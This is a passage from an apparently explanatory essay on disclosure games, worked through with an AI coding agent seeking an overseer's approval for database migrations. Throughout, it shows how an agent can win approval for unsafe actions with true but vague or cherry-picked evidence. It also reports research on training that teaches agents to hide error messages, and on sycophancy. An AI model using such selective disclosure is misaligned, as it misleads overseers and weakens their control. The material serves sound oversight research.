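The overseer can learn everything even when disclosure has a cost. Suppose disclosure costs the equivalent of 0.6 points in the example with four quality levels. In one equilibrium, the overseer treats silence as level 1, and an agent with level 2 prefers to disclose because 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 is more than 1. Only level 1 stays silent, so the overseer still learns everything. In another equilibrium, the overseer estimates 1.5 after silence. An agent with level 2 then prefers to stay silent too, which makes 1.5 the correct estimate.

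Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with less disclosure is more plausible. Suppose the agent could ask the overseer to treat its silence as a level of 1.5. An agent at level 1 or 2 would gain from this, while one at level 3 or 4 would still prefer to prove its quality. Only agents at levels 1 and 2 would therefore make the request, and their average is 1.5, so the request is credible. This argument assumes that the sender can explain its silence and that the receiver follows the reasoning.

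For some distributions, a sender facing a small disclosure cost never stays silent. Bertomeu and colleagues give the example of a Laplace distribution, where very bad outcomes are fairly common. With the standard scale, the average of all outcomes below any cutoff is at least one unit lower than the cutoff. If disclosure costs less than one unit, a sender at the cutoff would rather disclose than have the receiver assume that average.

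A single cutoff also fails to explain why company managers often forecast disappointing earnings, since it implies that nobody discloses news worse than the cutoff. To account for these forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues fit their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms. They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 4.0, where one unit is the standard deviation of actual earnings per share. These figures imply that about a third of firms would have a negative cost, meaning they gain from disclosing regardless of the effect on their share price. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news; without that assumption, many different costs fit the same data.

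### If the decision is yes or no

In both of these models, the sender gains from every rise in the estimate. This doesn't hold when the overseer can only approve or refuse. An agent whose migration is good enough to approve gains nothing by proving how good the migration is, so it has no reason to distinguish itself from agents with somewhat worse migrations.

Suppose a migration has a safety score that is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows the score and can make any true statement about it. The overseer gets the score minus 0.6 from approving and 0 from refusing, so the overseer approves if the expected score is at least 0.6.

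Under full disclosure, the overseer approves 40 percent of requests. If the agent instead says "the score is at least 0.2" whenever that is true, the overseer approves 80 percent, because scores between 0.2 and 1 average 0.6. Half of the approved requests have scores below 0.6. The overseer's average gain is zero, the same as if it had refused everything, compared with 0.08 under full disclosure.

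An agent with a score of 0.1 cannot make the same statement, because it would be false. It could truthfully say "at least 0.1", but an overseer who did not expect that statement can assume the agent has the lowest score consistent with it, and refuse. An agent with a score of 0.9 could prove its score, but it already has approval. So no agent gains by changing what it says.

Committing in advance would not get the agent any more than this. A group of scores wins approval only if it averages at least 0.6, and the largest such group is all scores from 0.2 upwards.

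This equilibrium is the best one for the agent, but there are others. Suppose the overseer refuses unless the statement rules out every score below 0.6. Agents with scores of at least 0.6 will then say "at least 0.6". Only worse agents are left to say "at least 0.2", so the overseer is right to refuse them, and approvals return to 40 percent. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.6 can hold in the same way. Kun Zhang's *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that full disclosure is the equilibrium the receiver prefers. Titova and Zhang also cite work by Glazer and Rubinstein, and by Sher, which found that the receiver can get its best outcome without commitment in games where the sender wants the same thing in every state.

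The overseer is better off here than in the previous section, where a pass had a fixed meaning and refusing a migration that was probably safe would have gone against its interest. Here, the meaning of "at least 0.2" depends on who the overseer expects to say it, so an overseer that expects the worst can refuse without acting against its interest.

### When withholding achieves as much as commitment

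Titova and Zhang prove that every equilibrium of such a game meets two conditions. The sender does at least as well in each state as it would by proving that state, and the receiver's action is the best one given what the message reveals. Conversely, any outcome that meets both conditions is an equilibrium outcome if it is *deterministic*, meaning that the state fully determines the action.

They use this to derive a test for whether commitment matters. The sender can get its full-commitment payoff without commitment, by withholding facts, exactly when some policy that is optimal under commitment is deterministic and leaves the sender at least as well off in every state as proving that state would. Such a policy always exists if the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously, as the safety score does.

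With only two states, withholding facts may get the agent fewer approvals than commitment would. In the original migration example, the agent's best test passes unsafe migrations at random, with probability 3/7. Without commitment, an agent that knows its migration is unsafe would always choose the message that wins approval, so the overseer would refuse, as in cheap talk. Withholding alone gets the agent only the 30 approvals it would get under full disclosure, compared with 60 under commitment.

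But a little more detail about the unsafe cases restores the other 30 approvals. Suppose each unsafe migration has one of seven equally common and equally harmful defects. The agent can say "this migration has none of the first four defects", which is true of all 30 safe migrations and of the 30 unsafe ones with one of the other three defects. The overseer's posterior probability that the migration is safe is then 0.5, and it approves 60 in 100. Titova and Zhang prove more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, the sender can come close to its commitment payoff if no single state has a large prior probability.

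The extra detail need not affect either side's payoff. Titova and Zhang add a random label and let the sender make true statements about it. If the agent writes its scripts evenly across the week, it could say "either this migration is safe, or I wrote it between Monday and Wednesday". This statement is again true of all the safe migrations and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Few overseers would accept such an odd statement, but the list of absent defects has the same effect and looks like an ordinary report.

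With more than two options, withholding facts may or may not be enough to achieve the sender's best policy. In one of Titova and Zhang's examples, the receiver takes the lowest action if the expected score is below 1/3, the middle one between 1/3 and 2/3, and the highest one above that. These actions are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the sender. Under the sender's best policy, the receiver takes the highest action for scores above 0.44 and for scores between 0.17 and 0.23. If the actions were refusal, a limited trial and a full release, an agent with a score of 0.2 would get a full release, while one with a score of 0.3 would get only a trial. The sender can achieve this by withholding alone, because every score gets at least as high an action as it would if the sender proved it to the receiver. The sender's average payoff is 2.08, compared with 1.33 under full disclosure.

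Now suppose that a trial requires an expected score of 0.6 and is worth 1 to the agent, while a full release requires 0.9 and is worth 1.1. With commitment, the agent would group all scores above 0.2 and get a trial for them, for an average payoff of 0.8. Without commitment, an agent with a score above 0.9 would prove it and get a full release. The remaining scores in the group would average only 0.55, too low for a trial, so the agent would have to narrow the group to scores between 0.3 and 0.9, and its average payoff would fall to 0.71.

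### If the sender chooses what to find out

The sender often decides how much it will know. *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies a sender that publicly chooses how much it will privately observe, then decides how much of this to reveal in verifiable messages. According to Kamenica, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) sets out the order of moves for one or more senders. Each sender chooses a test, sees the result privately and sends a message. The receiver sees which tests the senders chose and what messages they sent. Whatever the result, the sender has a message available that proves it.

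Suppose the agent publicly chooses its best test from the migration example but may withhold the result. It shows a pass and says nothing after a fail. The overseer knows that the agent ran the test and could have proved a pass, so it treats silence as a fail. The agent gets 60 approvals in 100, the same as if it had promised to report every result, so a duty to report results would not reduce its approvals. Kamenica thinks this equivalence may not be especially important, because full commitment usually describes the institution in question more closely. The case with withholding fits a coding agent fairly well, though, if the agent picks its own checks and its overseer can see the list.

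Escudé studies a receiver who cannot see which test the sender ran. In his model, what the sender can prove depends on how confident its own findings have made it. Suppose the agent can get a certificate only if its evidence makes the migration at least 90 percent likely to be safe. If the overseer took a certificate to mean 95 percent, the agent could secretly switch to a laxer test that only just reached 90, and collect more certificates. So in equilibrium the overseer takes a certificate to mean 90 percent, and the agent runs a test that only just reaches that level. The agent wins approval in 33 cases out of 100, and the overseer decides correctly in about 97.

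That is also what the overseer could get in the previous section by binding itself to a threshold of 0.9. Here it doesn't need to bind itself, because the agent cannot prove anything weaker than 90 percent. If a certificate required only 50 percent confidence, the agent would win 60 approvals. If it required certainty, the agent would find out the whole truth and reveal it. Escudé proves that, in general, the receiver does best when only the very best news can be proved, as in this last case. The sender does best when it can prove every degree of confidence, because it can then reach the full-commitment payoff. Giving an agent more ways to prove intermediate claims can therefore increase how much it steers the overseer.

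### Approve-or-refuse requests from an AI system

The yes-or-no failure applies to every such request, but how much the other failures matter depends on what the overseer does when it has no evidence.

If the overseer refuses by default, as with the threshold of 0.6 above, silence never wins approval, even though the agent might have had nothing to show. If the agent knows the score only half the time, it can say "at least 0.2" only half as often, and its approvals fall from 80 in 100 to 40. Uncertainty about what the agent knows therefore hurts the agent here. The overseer's main risk is a true but vague statement that covers just enough good cases to win approval.

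Now suppose the threshold is 0.4. The average score is 0.5, so the overseer approves if it hears nothing, as people may do with routine requests. Insisting on proof would work if the overseer knew that the agent always had the score, because agents with scores above 0.4 would prove them and only migrations below the threshold would come without proof.

If the agent knows the score only half the time, the overseer cannot keep to a demand for proof. Even if every informed agent with a score of at least 0.4 proved it, the requests without proof would have an average score of 0.414. That is above the approval threshold of 0.4, so the overseer would do better to approve them. In 20 cases out of 100, the agent would know that the score was below 0.4, keep quiet and get approval. If the agent knew the score 90 percent of the time, the average without proof would be 0.27, and the overseer could refuse.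 The overseer can keep to the demand only if the approval threshold is above Dye's cutoff, which is 0.41 when the agent is informed half the time and 0.24 when it is informed 90 percent of the time.

Disclosure costs matter least for requests where proof makes the difference between refusal and approval, because the agent will provide proof whenever the cost is less than the value of approval. When a small improvement in the overseer's estimate brings only a small gain, even a low cost can keep the agent silent. An agent that must not reveal customer records or security details cannot show some of its evidence, however much it would gain by doing so. Its overseer then has to decide, as in Dye's model, whether the evidence is missing because it is confidential or because it is bad.

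## Theory when only a few of many facts can be shown

A coding agent may run hundreds of checks before it asks for permission, and its overseer may have only a few minutes to decide. Somebody has to choose which results go into the report. This weakens the unravelling argument, because even an agent with nothing to hide leaves out most of its facts. If the agent chooses, it can pick the facts that favour approval without saying anything false.

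### Two passes out of ten

Suppose an action is safe with probability 0.5, and the overseer approves it if they judge it at least 70 percent likely to be safe. The agent has run ten independent tests. Each test passes with probability 0.8 if the action is safe and 0.4 if it is not. The report has room for two results. Whenever the agent has at least two passes, it shows two of them, chosen at random.

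A naive overseer treats the two passes as if the agent had run only those two tests. Both would pass with probability 0.8² = 0.64 if the action is safe and 0.4² = 0.16 if it is not, so

P(safe | two passes) = 0.64 × 0.5 / (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) = 0.80

and the overseer approves.

A sophisticated overseer works out how often the agent would have at least two passes to show. If the action is safe, the agent almost always has them. If it is unsafe, all ten tests fail with probability 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006, and exactly one passes with probability 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 0.040, so the agent has at least two passes 95.4 percent of the time. The posterior probability that the action is safe is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.954), or about 0.51, and the overseer refuses.

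| What the overseer sees | Approvals per 100 | Unsafe approvals | Overseer right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests picked at random | 40 | 8 | 74 |
| Two passes picked by the agent, naive overseer | 98 | 48 | 52 |
| Two passes picked by the agent, sophisticated overseer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All ten results | 47 | 3 | 91 |

The sophisticated overseer avoids the mistake but learns almost nothing from the report. The overseer would learn more from two tests it drew itself, or from two that the report always had to include.

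A longer report can help the agent. Suppose the report has room for five results, and the agent shows five passes whenever it has them. The naive overseer's posterior rises to 0.97 and the sophisticated overseer's to 0.73, which is now enough for approval. Even the sophisticated overseer then approves 68 actions in 100, 18 of them unsafe. With room for seven results, the overseer could insist on seven passes and make the same decisions as with the full record, because seven is the lowest number of passes out of ten that justifies approval.

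The overseer also needs to know that there were ten tests. If it thinks the agent was equally likely to have run two or ten, its posterior after two passes is 0.60. It then refuses an agent that ran only two tests and passed both, although that agent deserved approval. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the agent could overcome such doubts by making each test stricter, but here the tests are fixed.

### When the best results tell more than random ones

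Selected evidence can still be useful to an evaluator who allows for the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a few random observations with one who sees the same number of observations, chosen as the highest from a larger batch of known size. Which evaluator decides better depends on how the noise in the observations is distributed.

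Suppose each test gives a score instead of a pass or a fail. A safe action scores 1 plus noise and an unsafe one scores 0 plus noise. The overseer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the action is safe and considers both mistakes equally bad. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one random score lets the overseer decide correctly 69 times in 100, and the best of ten scores raises this to 81. If the noise follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that it is never negative and rarely large, one random score does better than the best of ten, with 82 correct decisions in 100 compared with 69.

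With exponential noise, only an unsafe action can score below 1. A random score reveals that an unsafe action is unsafe 63 percent of the time, but the highest of ten scores does so only 1 percent of the time. With normal noise, the most informative scores are the very high ones, which an unsafe action seldom reaches even in ten attempts. Pass-or-fail tests are closer to the exponential case, since a failure reveals a lot about the action and the agent can omit it.

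More generally, an evaluator who knows the batch size can correct for the inflation in the best score. The effect of selection then depends on how much the best score varies. The best of ten normal noise terms has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single term, while for exponential noise it rises from 1 to 1.24. Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for an evaluator who sees one observation. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x, a larger batch helps when the logarithm of −log F(x) is a concave function of x and hurts when it is convex. Only the Gumbel distribution satisfies both conditions, so selection makes no difference under Gumbel noise.

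Only an evaluator who knows about the selection gets these gains. In the example with normal noise, a naive overseer who treats the best of ten as a random score approves nearly everything and is right 51% of the time.

Di Tillio and colleagues also let a biased sender pick the sample. If the sender must show a fixed number of observations, there is an equilibrium in which it shows the highest ones. If it may show as many as it likes, unravelling returns, and the evaluator learns as much as if it had seen the whole batch. An evaluator who finds reading burdensome may still prefer a fixed limit. When the sender can easily run extra tests and the noise is close enough to normal, a limit of one observation gives the sender a reason to run many tests in search of a good score. The evaluator then learns a lot from that one score while reading very little. The same limit would be a bad idea for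 approval requests with pass-or-fail checks.

### Choosing which evidence earns approval

An overseer can also decide in advance which evidence it will accept. Suppose again that the agent can show only two of ten pass-or-fail test results, and that approving an unsafe action is as bad as rejecting a safe one. If the overseer approves only when the agent shows passes on tests 1 and 2, it is right 74 times in 100. If it also accepts passes on tests 3 and 4 as an alternative, it is right 79 times, because a safe action that fails test 1 or 2 can still be approved. Adding tests 5 and 6 as a third option lowers the figure to 77, because it raises the chance of approval more for unsafe actions than for safe ones.

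There are 45 possible pairs of tests, and so about 35 trillion lists of pairs the receiver could accept. Most of these lists are equivalent if the tests are identical, but real tests differ in what they catch. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study the general problem using the payoffs from the migration example. The state of the world determines which pieces of evidence the sender has, and the sender can withhold evidence but not forge it. Finding the receiver's best acceptance rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

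An overseer can get at least half of the best possible result by approving everything or refusing everything, whichever is right more often, because that choice is right at least half the time. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed share above one half is also NP-hard. These results are about the worst case, and the problem becomes easy if, for example, the sender can prove any true statement about the state.

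As Glazer and Rubinstein showed, the overseer does not need to commit to its best rule, because the rule is also an equilibrium. In the example, an agent that shows passes on tests 5 and 8 probably lacks both accepted pairs, since it would otherwise have shown one of them. Its action is only about 16 percent likely to be safe, so the overseer should refuse it. But approving the action whenever the agent shows any two passes is also an equilibrium, and the overseer is then right only 52 percent of the time. Hoefer and colleagues show that a bad equilibrium can leave the receiver with as little as half of what commitment would give it.

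They also consider a sender that commits to a policy for showing evidence. Restrictions on evidence can lower the sender's highest possible approval rate below the prior divided by the threshold, but never raise it above that. Computing the sender's best policy is even harder in general than computing the receiver's best rule, but it becomes easy if some message is available in every state, as silence usually is. An overseer therefore cannot rely on the best policy being too hard for the agent to compute.

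### Highlighting for someone with the same goal

So far, the agent has chosen facts to win approval. But the overseer needs someone to choose the facts, and a well-meaning agent could choose helpful ones. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and highlights a few for a human who will decide. A hiring manager might see a handful of entries from a long application. The algorithm reports each chosen feature accurately, and all the main results assume that it shares the human's goal of making the best decision.

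They compare naive and sophisticated receivers. For a sophisticated receiver, the choice of features can itself be very informative. Suppose a migration causes either 0 or 1 minute of downtime and damages either 0 or 9 tables, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the downtime if their sum is odd, and the damage otherwise. A sophisticated receiver who sees "1 minute of downtime" can work out that no tables were damaged, and can likewise work out the missing number in the other three cases.

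A naive receiver who sees only the downtime guesses the average damage, 4.5 tables, and is always off by 4.5. Its average squared error under this policy is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the damage. Replacing the 9 with a large enough odd number makes the gap as large as we like. Conversely, a policy that is best for a naive receiver may give a sophisticated one much less information than a coded policy would.

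Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy for a sophisticated receiver is NP-hard, even if every feature is yes-or-no and the algorithm can show only one. This is hard because a message's meaning depends on all the cases in which the algorithm sends it. Moving one case from one message to another changes how the receiver should read both, so the algorithm has to choose the messages for all cases together. Guo and Spiess show that the problem is at least as hard as a known hard problem, sorting points into two clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its cluster.

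A naive receiver interprets a message the same way whatever the policy is, so the algorithm can take each case separately, try every small set of features and keep the one that leads to the best decision. With 43 features and at most three shown, there are 13,288 sets to try per case.

If the features are independent and yes-or-no, the best policy for a naive receiver is even simpler. It shows the values that differ most from what the receiver expects. Suppose each of a large number of facts is true with probability 0.2, and the algorithm can show a tenth of them. If it always shows the same tenth, the average squared error is 0.144 per fact. If it instead shows facts that are true, the error falls to 0.096 for a naive receiver and to 0.080 for a sophisticated one, who realises that the facts the algorithm passed over are false.

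Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive receivers. A sophisticated receiver with correct beliefs does at least as well as a naive one under any given policy, so a policy that works for the naive receiver also works for the sophisticated one. They expect real people to be a mixture of the two. Laboratory experiments have measured how far people neglect selection.

### Why ten features beat forty-three

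Showing a naive receiver more facts can make its decision worse. Suppose at most one of two components is faulty, and the three possible cases are equally likely. A receiver who hears that the first component works raises its probability that the second is faulty from one third to one half. If both components work, this true statement has made the receiver's beliefs less accurate overall.

Guo and Spiess find the same effect in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. A naive reader estimates a home's market value and its other characteristics. The algorithm can show up to 43 features but not the value itself. The error is 1 when the algorithm shows nothing, and half of the score depends on the value.

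| What the algorithm shows | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| As many features as help, chosen for each home (median 25) | 0.132 |

Guo and Spiess explain that features with only a weak connection to the value can push the reader's estimate the wrong way. But the algorithm also uses the home's actual value, which the reader doesn't have, to pick each feature by how much closer it would bring the reader to that value. This matters because even all 43 features together leave the value uncertain. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the algorithm can include the large rooms and leave out the old heating system, which raises the reader's estimate towards the correct figure. The ten features are therefore chosen to move a trusting reader towards an answer the algorithm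 already has, not simply for their importance.

The simulation has no human readers, and its sophisticated reader depends heavily on the statistical model. With three features chosen for each home, the naive reader's error on the real homes was 0.249 and the sophisticated reader's was 0.264. On fresh artificial data from the fitted model, the sophisticated reader's error was lower, at 0.229 compared with 0.271 for the naive reader. Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to the real homes not following the model that the sophisticated reader used to interpret the selection. So a receiver who reasons about why someone chose certain facts can end up less accurate if they have a poor idea of what the alternatives were.

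### Learning when to show anything

Guo and Spiess treat the way the human updates as known. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, instead estimate the human response from data. Their system can show a person supporting information, such as another model's prediction, in only a limited share of cases. In each case, it decides whether to show the information in full or withhold it.

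For each case, the *value of information* is the person's expected error without the information minus their expected error with it. The best policy shows the information in the cases where this value is highest, up to the limit, and never where it is negative. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the information, so the system compares different people who judged the case under each condition and trains a model to predict the difference for new cases.

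Prediction errors can make the learned policy worse than never showing anything. If the policy shows the information in a share B of cases and its estimates of the information's value have a root-mean-square error of ε, its average loss is at most √B × ε higher than if it showed nothing. For example, with B = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, people would make at most 5 more mistakes per 100 decisions.

In two user studies, the learned policy did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the information, though the advantage varied between tasks. A comparison by Giacchetta and colleagues suggests participants may follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it.

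The method assumes that a person's decision depends only on what the system shows in that case, which fits a naive receiver. A sophisticated receiver who learned the policy would also draw conclusions when the system showed nothing, so data from people who did not know the policy might predict the receiver's decisions badly.

### If the agent wants something else

The same techniques work for an agent with a different goal, and the agent doesn't have to make any false statements. In the housing simulation, the algorithm could score each feature by how close it brought the reader's estimate to an inflated price instead of the correct one. A learned disclosure policy could minimize the probability of refusal instead of the person's error, and it would then learn to show information wherever that made approval more likely.

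Guo and Spiess acknowledge that an algorithm whose goals differ from the decision-maker's could deceive by failing to highlight the most relevant features, and they leave this case for later work. They suggest that highlighting may still lead to reasonable decisions when the goals partly differ, because the algorithm cannot change the values it reports.

In the ten-test example, accurate values alone give the overseer little protection. Suppose the agent shares the overseer's goal but can still show only two results. It shows two passes if at least seven tests passed, and two failures otherwise. A naive overseer approves after two passes, when its posterior is 0.80, and refuses after two failures, when it is 0.10. It makes the same decisions as it would with the full record and is right 91 times in 100. With an agent that wants approval regardless, the same overseer is right 52 times in 100.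 When the action is safe, both agents usually show two passes.

A sophisticated overseer therefore has to judge the agent's goal as well as the evidence. Two passes give a posterior of 0.94 if the overseer is sure the agent shares its goal, but only 0.51 if it is sure the agent only wants approval. For its posterior to reach the approval threshold of 0.7, the overseer must think the agent is at least 62 percent likely to share its goal.

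## Formal models of an AI system informing its overseer

The agent's payoff in the migration example, 1 from approval and nothing from refusal, is an assumption. An AI system's preference for approval needs more explanation than a prosecutor's preference for convictions, and it usually comes from training. In these models, a preference is only a payoff that the system's behaviour tends to increase, so the argument does not depend on whether the system wants anything.

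### Where a preference for approval could come from

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did. They prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, this training favours the policy whose results look best to the evaluators, which may not be the policy with the best results. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

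Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because it takes longer to find. If half of all attempts succeed, showing errors is worth 2 on average and hiding them is worth 1. But the evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who assigns probability h to a hidden failure values such a log at −4h, so a hidden failure looks better than a visible one whenever h is below 0.5. If h is 0.25, hiding errors appears to be worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for showing them, so training favours hiding them.

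Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate its results more. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*. The agent then gives up some real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by printing a long log the user would rather not read. If training selects a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that training would have passed over.

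The evaluator in this model is naive, because they interpret a silent log the same way whatever the agent's policy is. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, which they consider unrealistic. The average rating then equals the average true value, just as posteriors average to the prior. But that only helps if the reward follows the evaluator's estimate. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each approval, its payoff is the earlier step function, and it still has a reason to aim for 60 approvals in 100, even with a perfect evaluator.

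Training could also take the evaluator's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, and the adjusted training found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so it was impossible to infer from the evaluator's choices how much they disliked the suppression.

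Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks can make it prefer approval, even without a human evaluator, because it can't finish a task if it is refused permission. A penalty for damage may not remove this preference. Suppose the agent gets 1 for completing a migration and loses 5 if somebody traces damage back to it, which happens for one unsafe migration in ten. An unsafe migration is still worth 0.5 to the agent on average, so its best test does not change.

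Training may also reward a system for agreeing with its overseer rather than for favouring a particular decision. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is why models abandon answers when a user questions them. The explanation fits the behaviour reported in the paper, but the study could not examine the models' internals. A system trained this way might omit bad news when the overseer seems keen to go ahead and good news when the overseer seems doubtful. The overseer would then find silence harder to interpret, because unravelling requires them to know which decision the sender favours.

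### In what sense fixed weights are a commitment

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any input. Once the weights are fixed, the probability of each report in each situation is fixed too, even before anyone has written the migration in question. The weights therefore look like a disclosure policy chosen in advance.

However, commitment in the theory requires the sender to keep to its rule even when breaking it would benefit it. With its best test, the agent reports a problem in 40 of the 70 unsafe cases, although reporting a pass would win approval in each of those 40. If training rewards each approval separately while evaluators go on trusting a pass, it will push the agent to report a pass in those cases too. Once the evaluators notice, they will stop trusting a pass, and the agent will again be a cheap-talk sender whom nobody believes.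 Training can be expected to produce the committed policy only if evaluators learn the agent's habits and the reward covers enough cases that losing trust would lower it. So fixed weights stop the agent from revising its policy during deployment, but they don't ensure that the policy is the one a committed sender would choose.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a human who knows the AI's fixed policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that 70 percent of the claims she considers 70 percent likely are true. This holds even if the AI hides things from her, because hiding makes her less certain without making her probabilities miscalibrated. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, she needs to know the starting policy and the rule for updating it.

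An overseer who is unsure of the agent's policy can still be calibrated if her probabilities for the possible policies are calibrated. This gives her limited protection, because her beliefs are correct on average over those policies and she is dealing with only one of them. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the agent passes only safe migrations and a 40 percent chance that it passes everything. With a prior of 0.3, her posterior after a pass is 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.52, and she approves. If the agent is the kind that passes everything, she therefore approves every migration, safe or not. If she had thought the two kinds equally likely, her posterior would have been 0.46, and she would have approved nothing, even from an agent that passes only safe migrations.

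Publishing the weights would not show which kind it is, because nobody can read a large model's reporting habits directly from them, so the overseer has to learn from past cases. If about half of the approved migrations are safe, it takes nearly 400 approvals with known outcomes to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Refused migrations usually never run, so the overseer may not find out how many of them would have been safe. The record also becomes less useful when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and a long record of routine migrations is a poor guide to an unusual one.

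### A limit on what the overseer can gain

Even an overseer who knows the policy perfectly may gain little from the reports. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, bound this gain in a model where the AI sees n bits and the human guesses them. The human gets a point for each correct guess, and the AI gets a point each time the human guesses 1. The AI commits to a policy that the human knows, then sends one message about all the bits.

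Each bit can represent a migration, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and a guess of 1 can represent an approval. The model then extends the original example to n migrations covered by a single report. With only one migration, the agent's best test leaves the overseer no better off than it would be with the prior alone.

Let R₀ be the number of correct guesses the human expects from the prior alone, and R the number under a policy that is best for the AI. If several policies are equally good for the AI, R refers to the one that is best for the human. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

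R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2

The human would get all n bits right with full information, so a misaligned AI closes at most half of the gap between the prior and full information. Guessing the more likely value of each bit is right at least half the time, so R₀ is at least n/2 and R is at most 3/2 of R₀. For ten migrations with a prior of 0.3 each, R₀ is 7, and closing half of the gap to 10 gives a limit of 8.5.

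The proof has two parts. The first shows that the AI's gains limit the human's. For any bit, count one point if the human is right and another if the human guesses 1. The total is at most 2 if the bit is 1 and at most 1 if the bit is 0. Let S be the expected number of guesses of 1, and P the expected number of bits that are 1. Then

R + S ≤ n + P

The second part shows that the AI can always make S fairly large. The AI draws a decoy, a second string of bits from the same prior, and shows the human both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so wherever at least one string has a 1, the real bit is 1 with probability at least one half, and the human guesses 1. For a bit whose prior probability of being 1 is p, the human guesses 1 with probability 2p − p². If the AI had only that bit to deal with, it could raise this probability to at most 2p, or to 1 if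 p is above one half. The decoy always raises it at least halfway from p to that maximum.

Let M be the sum of these maximums over all the bits. The decoy policy shows that S is at least (P + M)/2 under the AI's best policy. R₀ equals n + P − M. For example, a single migration with a prior of 0.3 gives 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. Substituting the lower bound on S into the inequality above gives the result.

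If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing. The AI can use the best test for each bit separately and reach the full M, which leaves the human with n + P − M, which equals R₀. With ten independent migrations, the overseer would make 7 correct decisions with or without the report. If the bits are close to independent, the gain is small. For example, when every combination of bits is at least 95 percent as likely as under independence, the human gains at most 0.05 correct guesses per bit.

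Connections between the bits can help the human because one message has to work for all of them. A message that keeps one bit at exactly 50 percent may give away another. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits and six possible states. Five of the bits have a prior probability of 0.5 and the third has 0.4, so R₀ is 3.1. Each message in the AI's best policy leaves the human with two equally likely states:

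| Human's guess | The two possible states | How often | Bits guessed correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 or 100110 | 20% | 5 |
| 011111 | 001000 or 010111 | 40% | 3.5 |
| 111011 | 100011 or 111000 | 20% | 4 |
| 111111 | 010111 or 111000 | 20% | 3.5 |

After the first message, the human knows the first four bits for certain. The human gets 3.9 bits right on average, which is 39/31 (about 1.26) times R₀. The AI gets 5 guesses of 1, fewer than the 5.8 it could have had if the bits were independent. Yachbes and Tardos confirm that 5 is its maximum by assigning a dual value to each state, a method that Dworczak and Kolotilin developed in general form. The largest possible ratio is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is not yet known.

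The 3/2 result is an upper bound on what the human gains, so the word "guarantees" in the title could mislead. The lower bound is R₀, and it holds only for an overseer who knows the policy. The result also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, that the AI sees every bit, and that there is only one AI. Competition between several AIs might make them reveal more information.

### Why an AI with the same goals may still withhold facts

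Emmons and colleagues test whether only misaligned systems withhold information. They use *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff but only the human knows what she values. Each may also see things that the other cannot. The assistant *interferes* with the human's observations if it takes an action that tells her less than another action with the same effects on the world would have.

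An assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes reveals more. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time and the log is off by default. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human expects −0.5 from the experiment and doesn't run it. If the assistant turns the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success and expects 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' example learned to hide its errors. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what the human observes if it has no private information and the human plays optimally.

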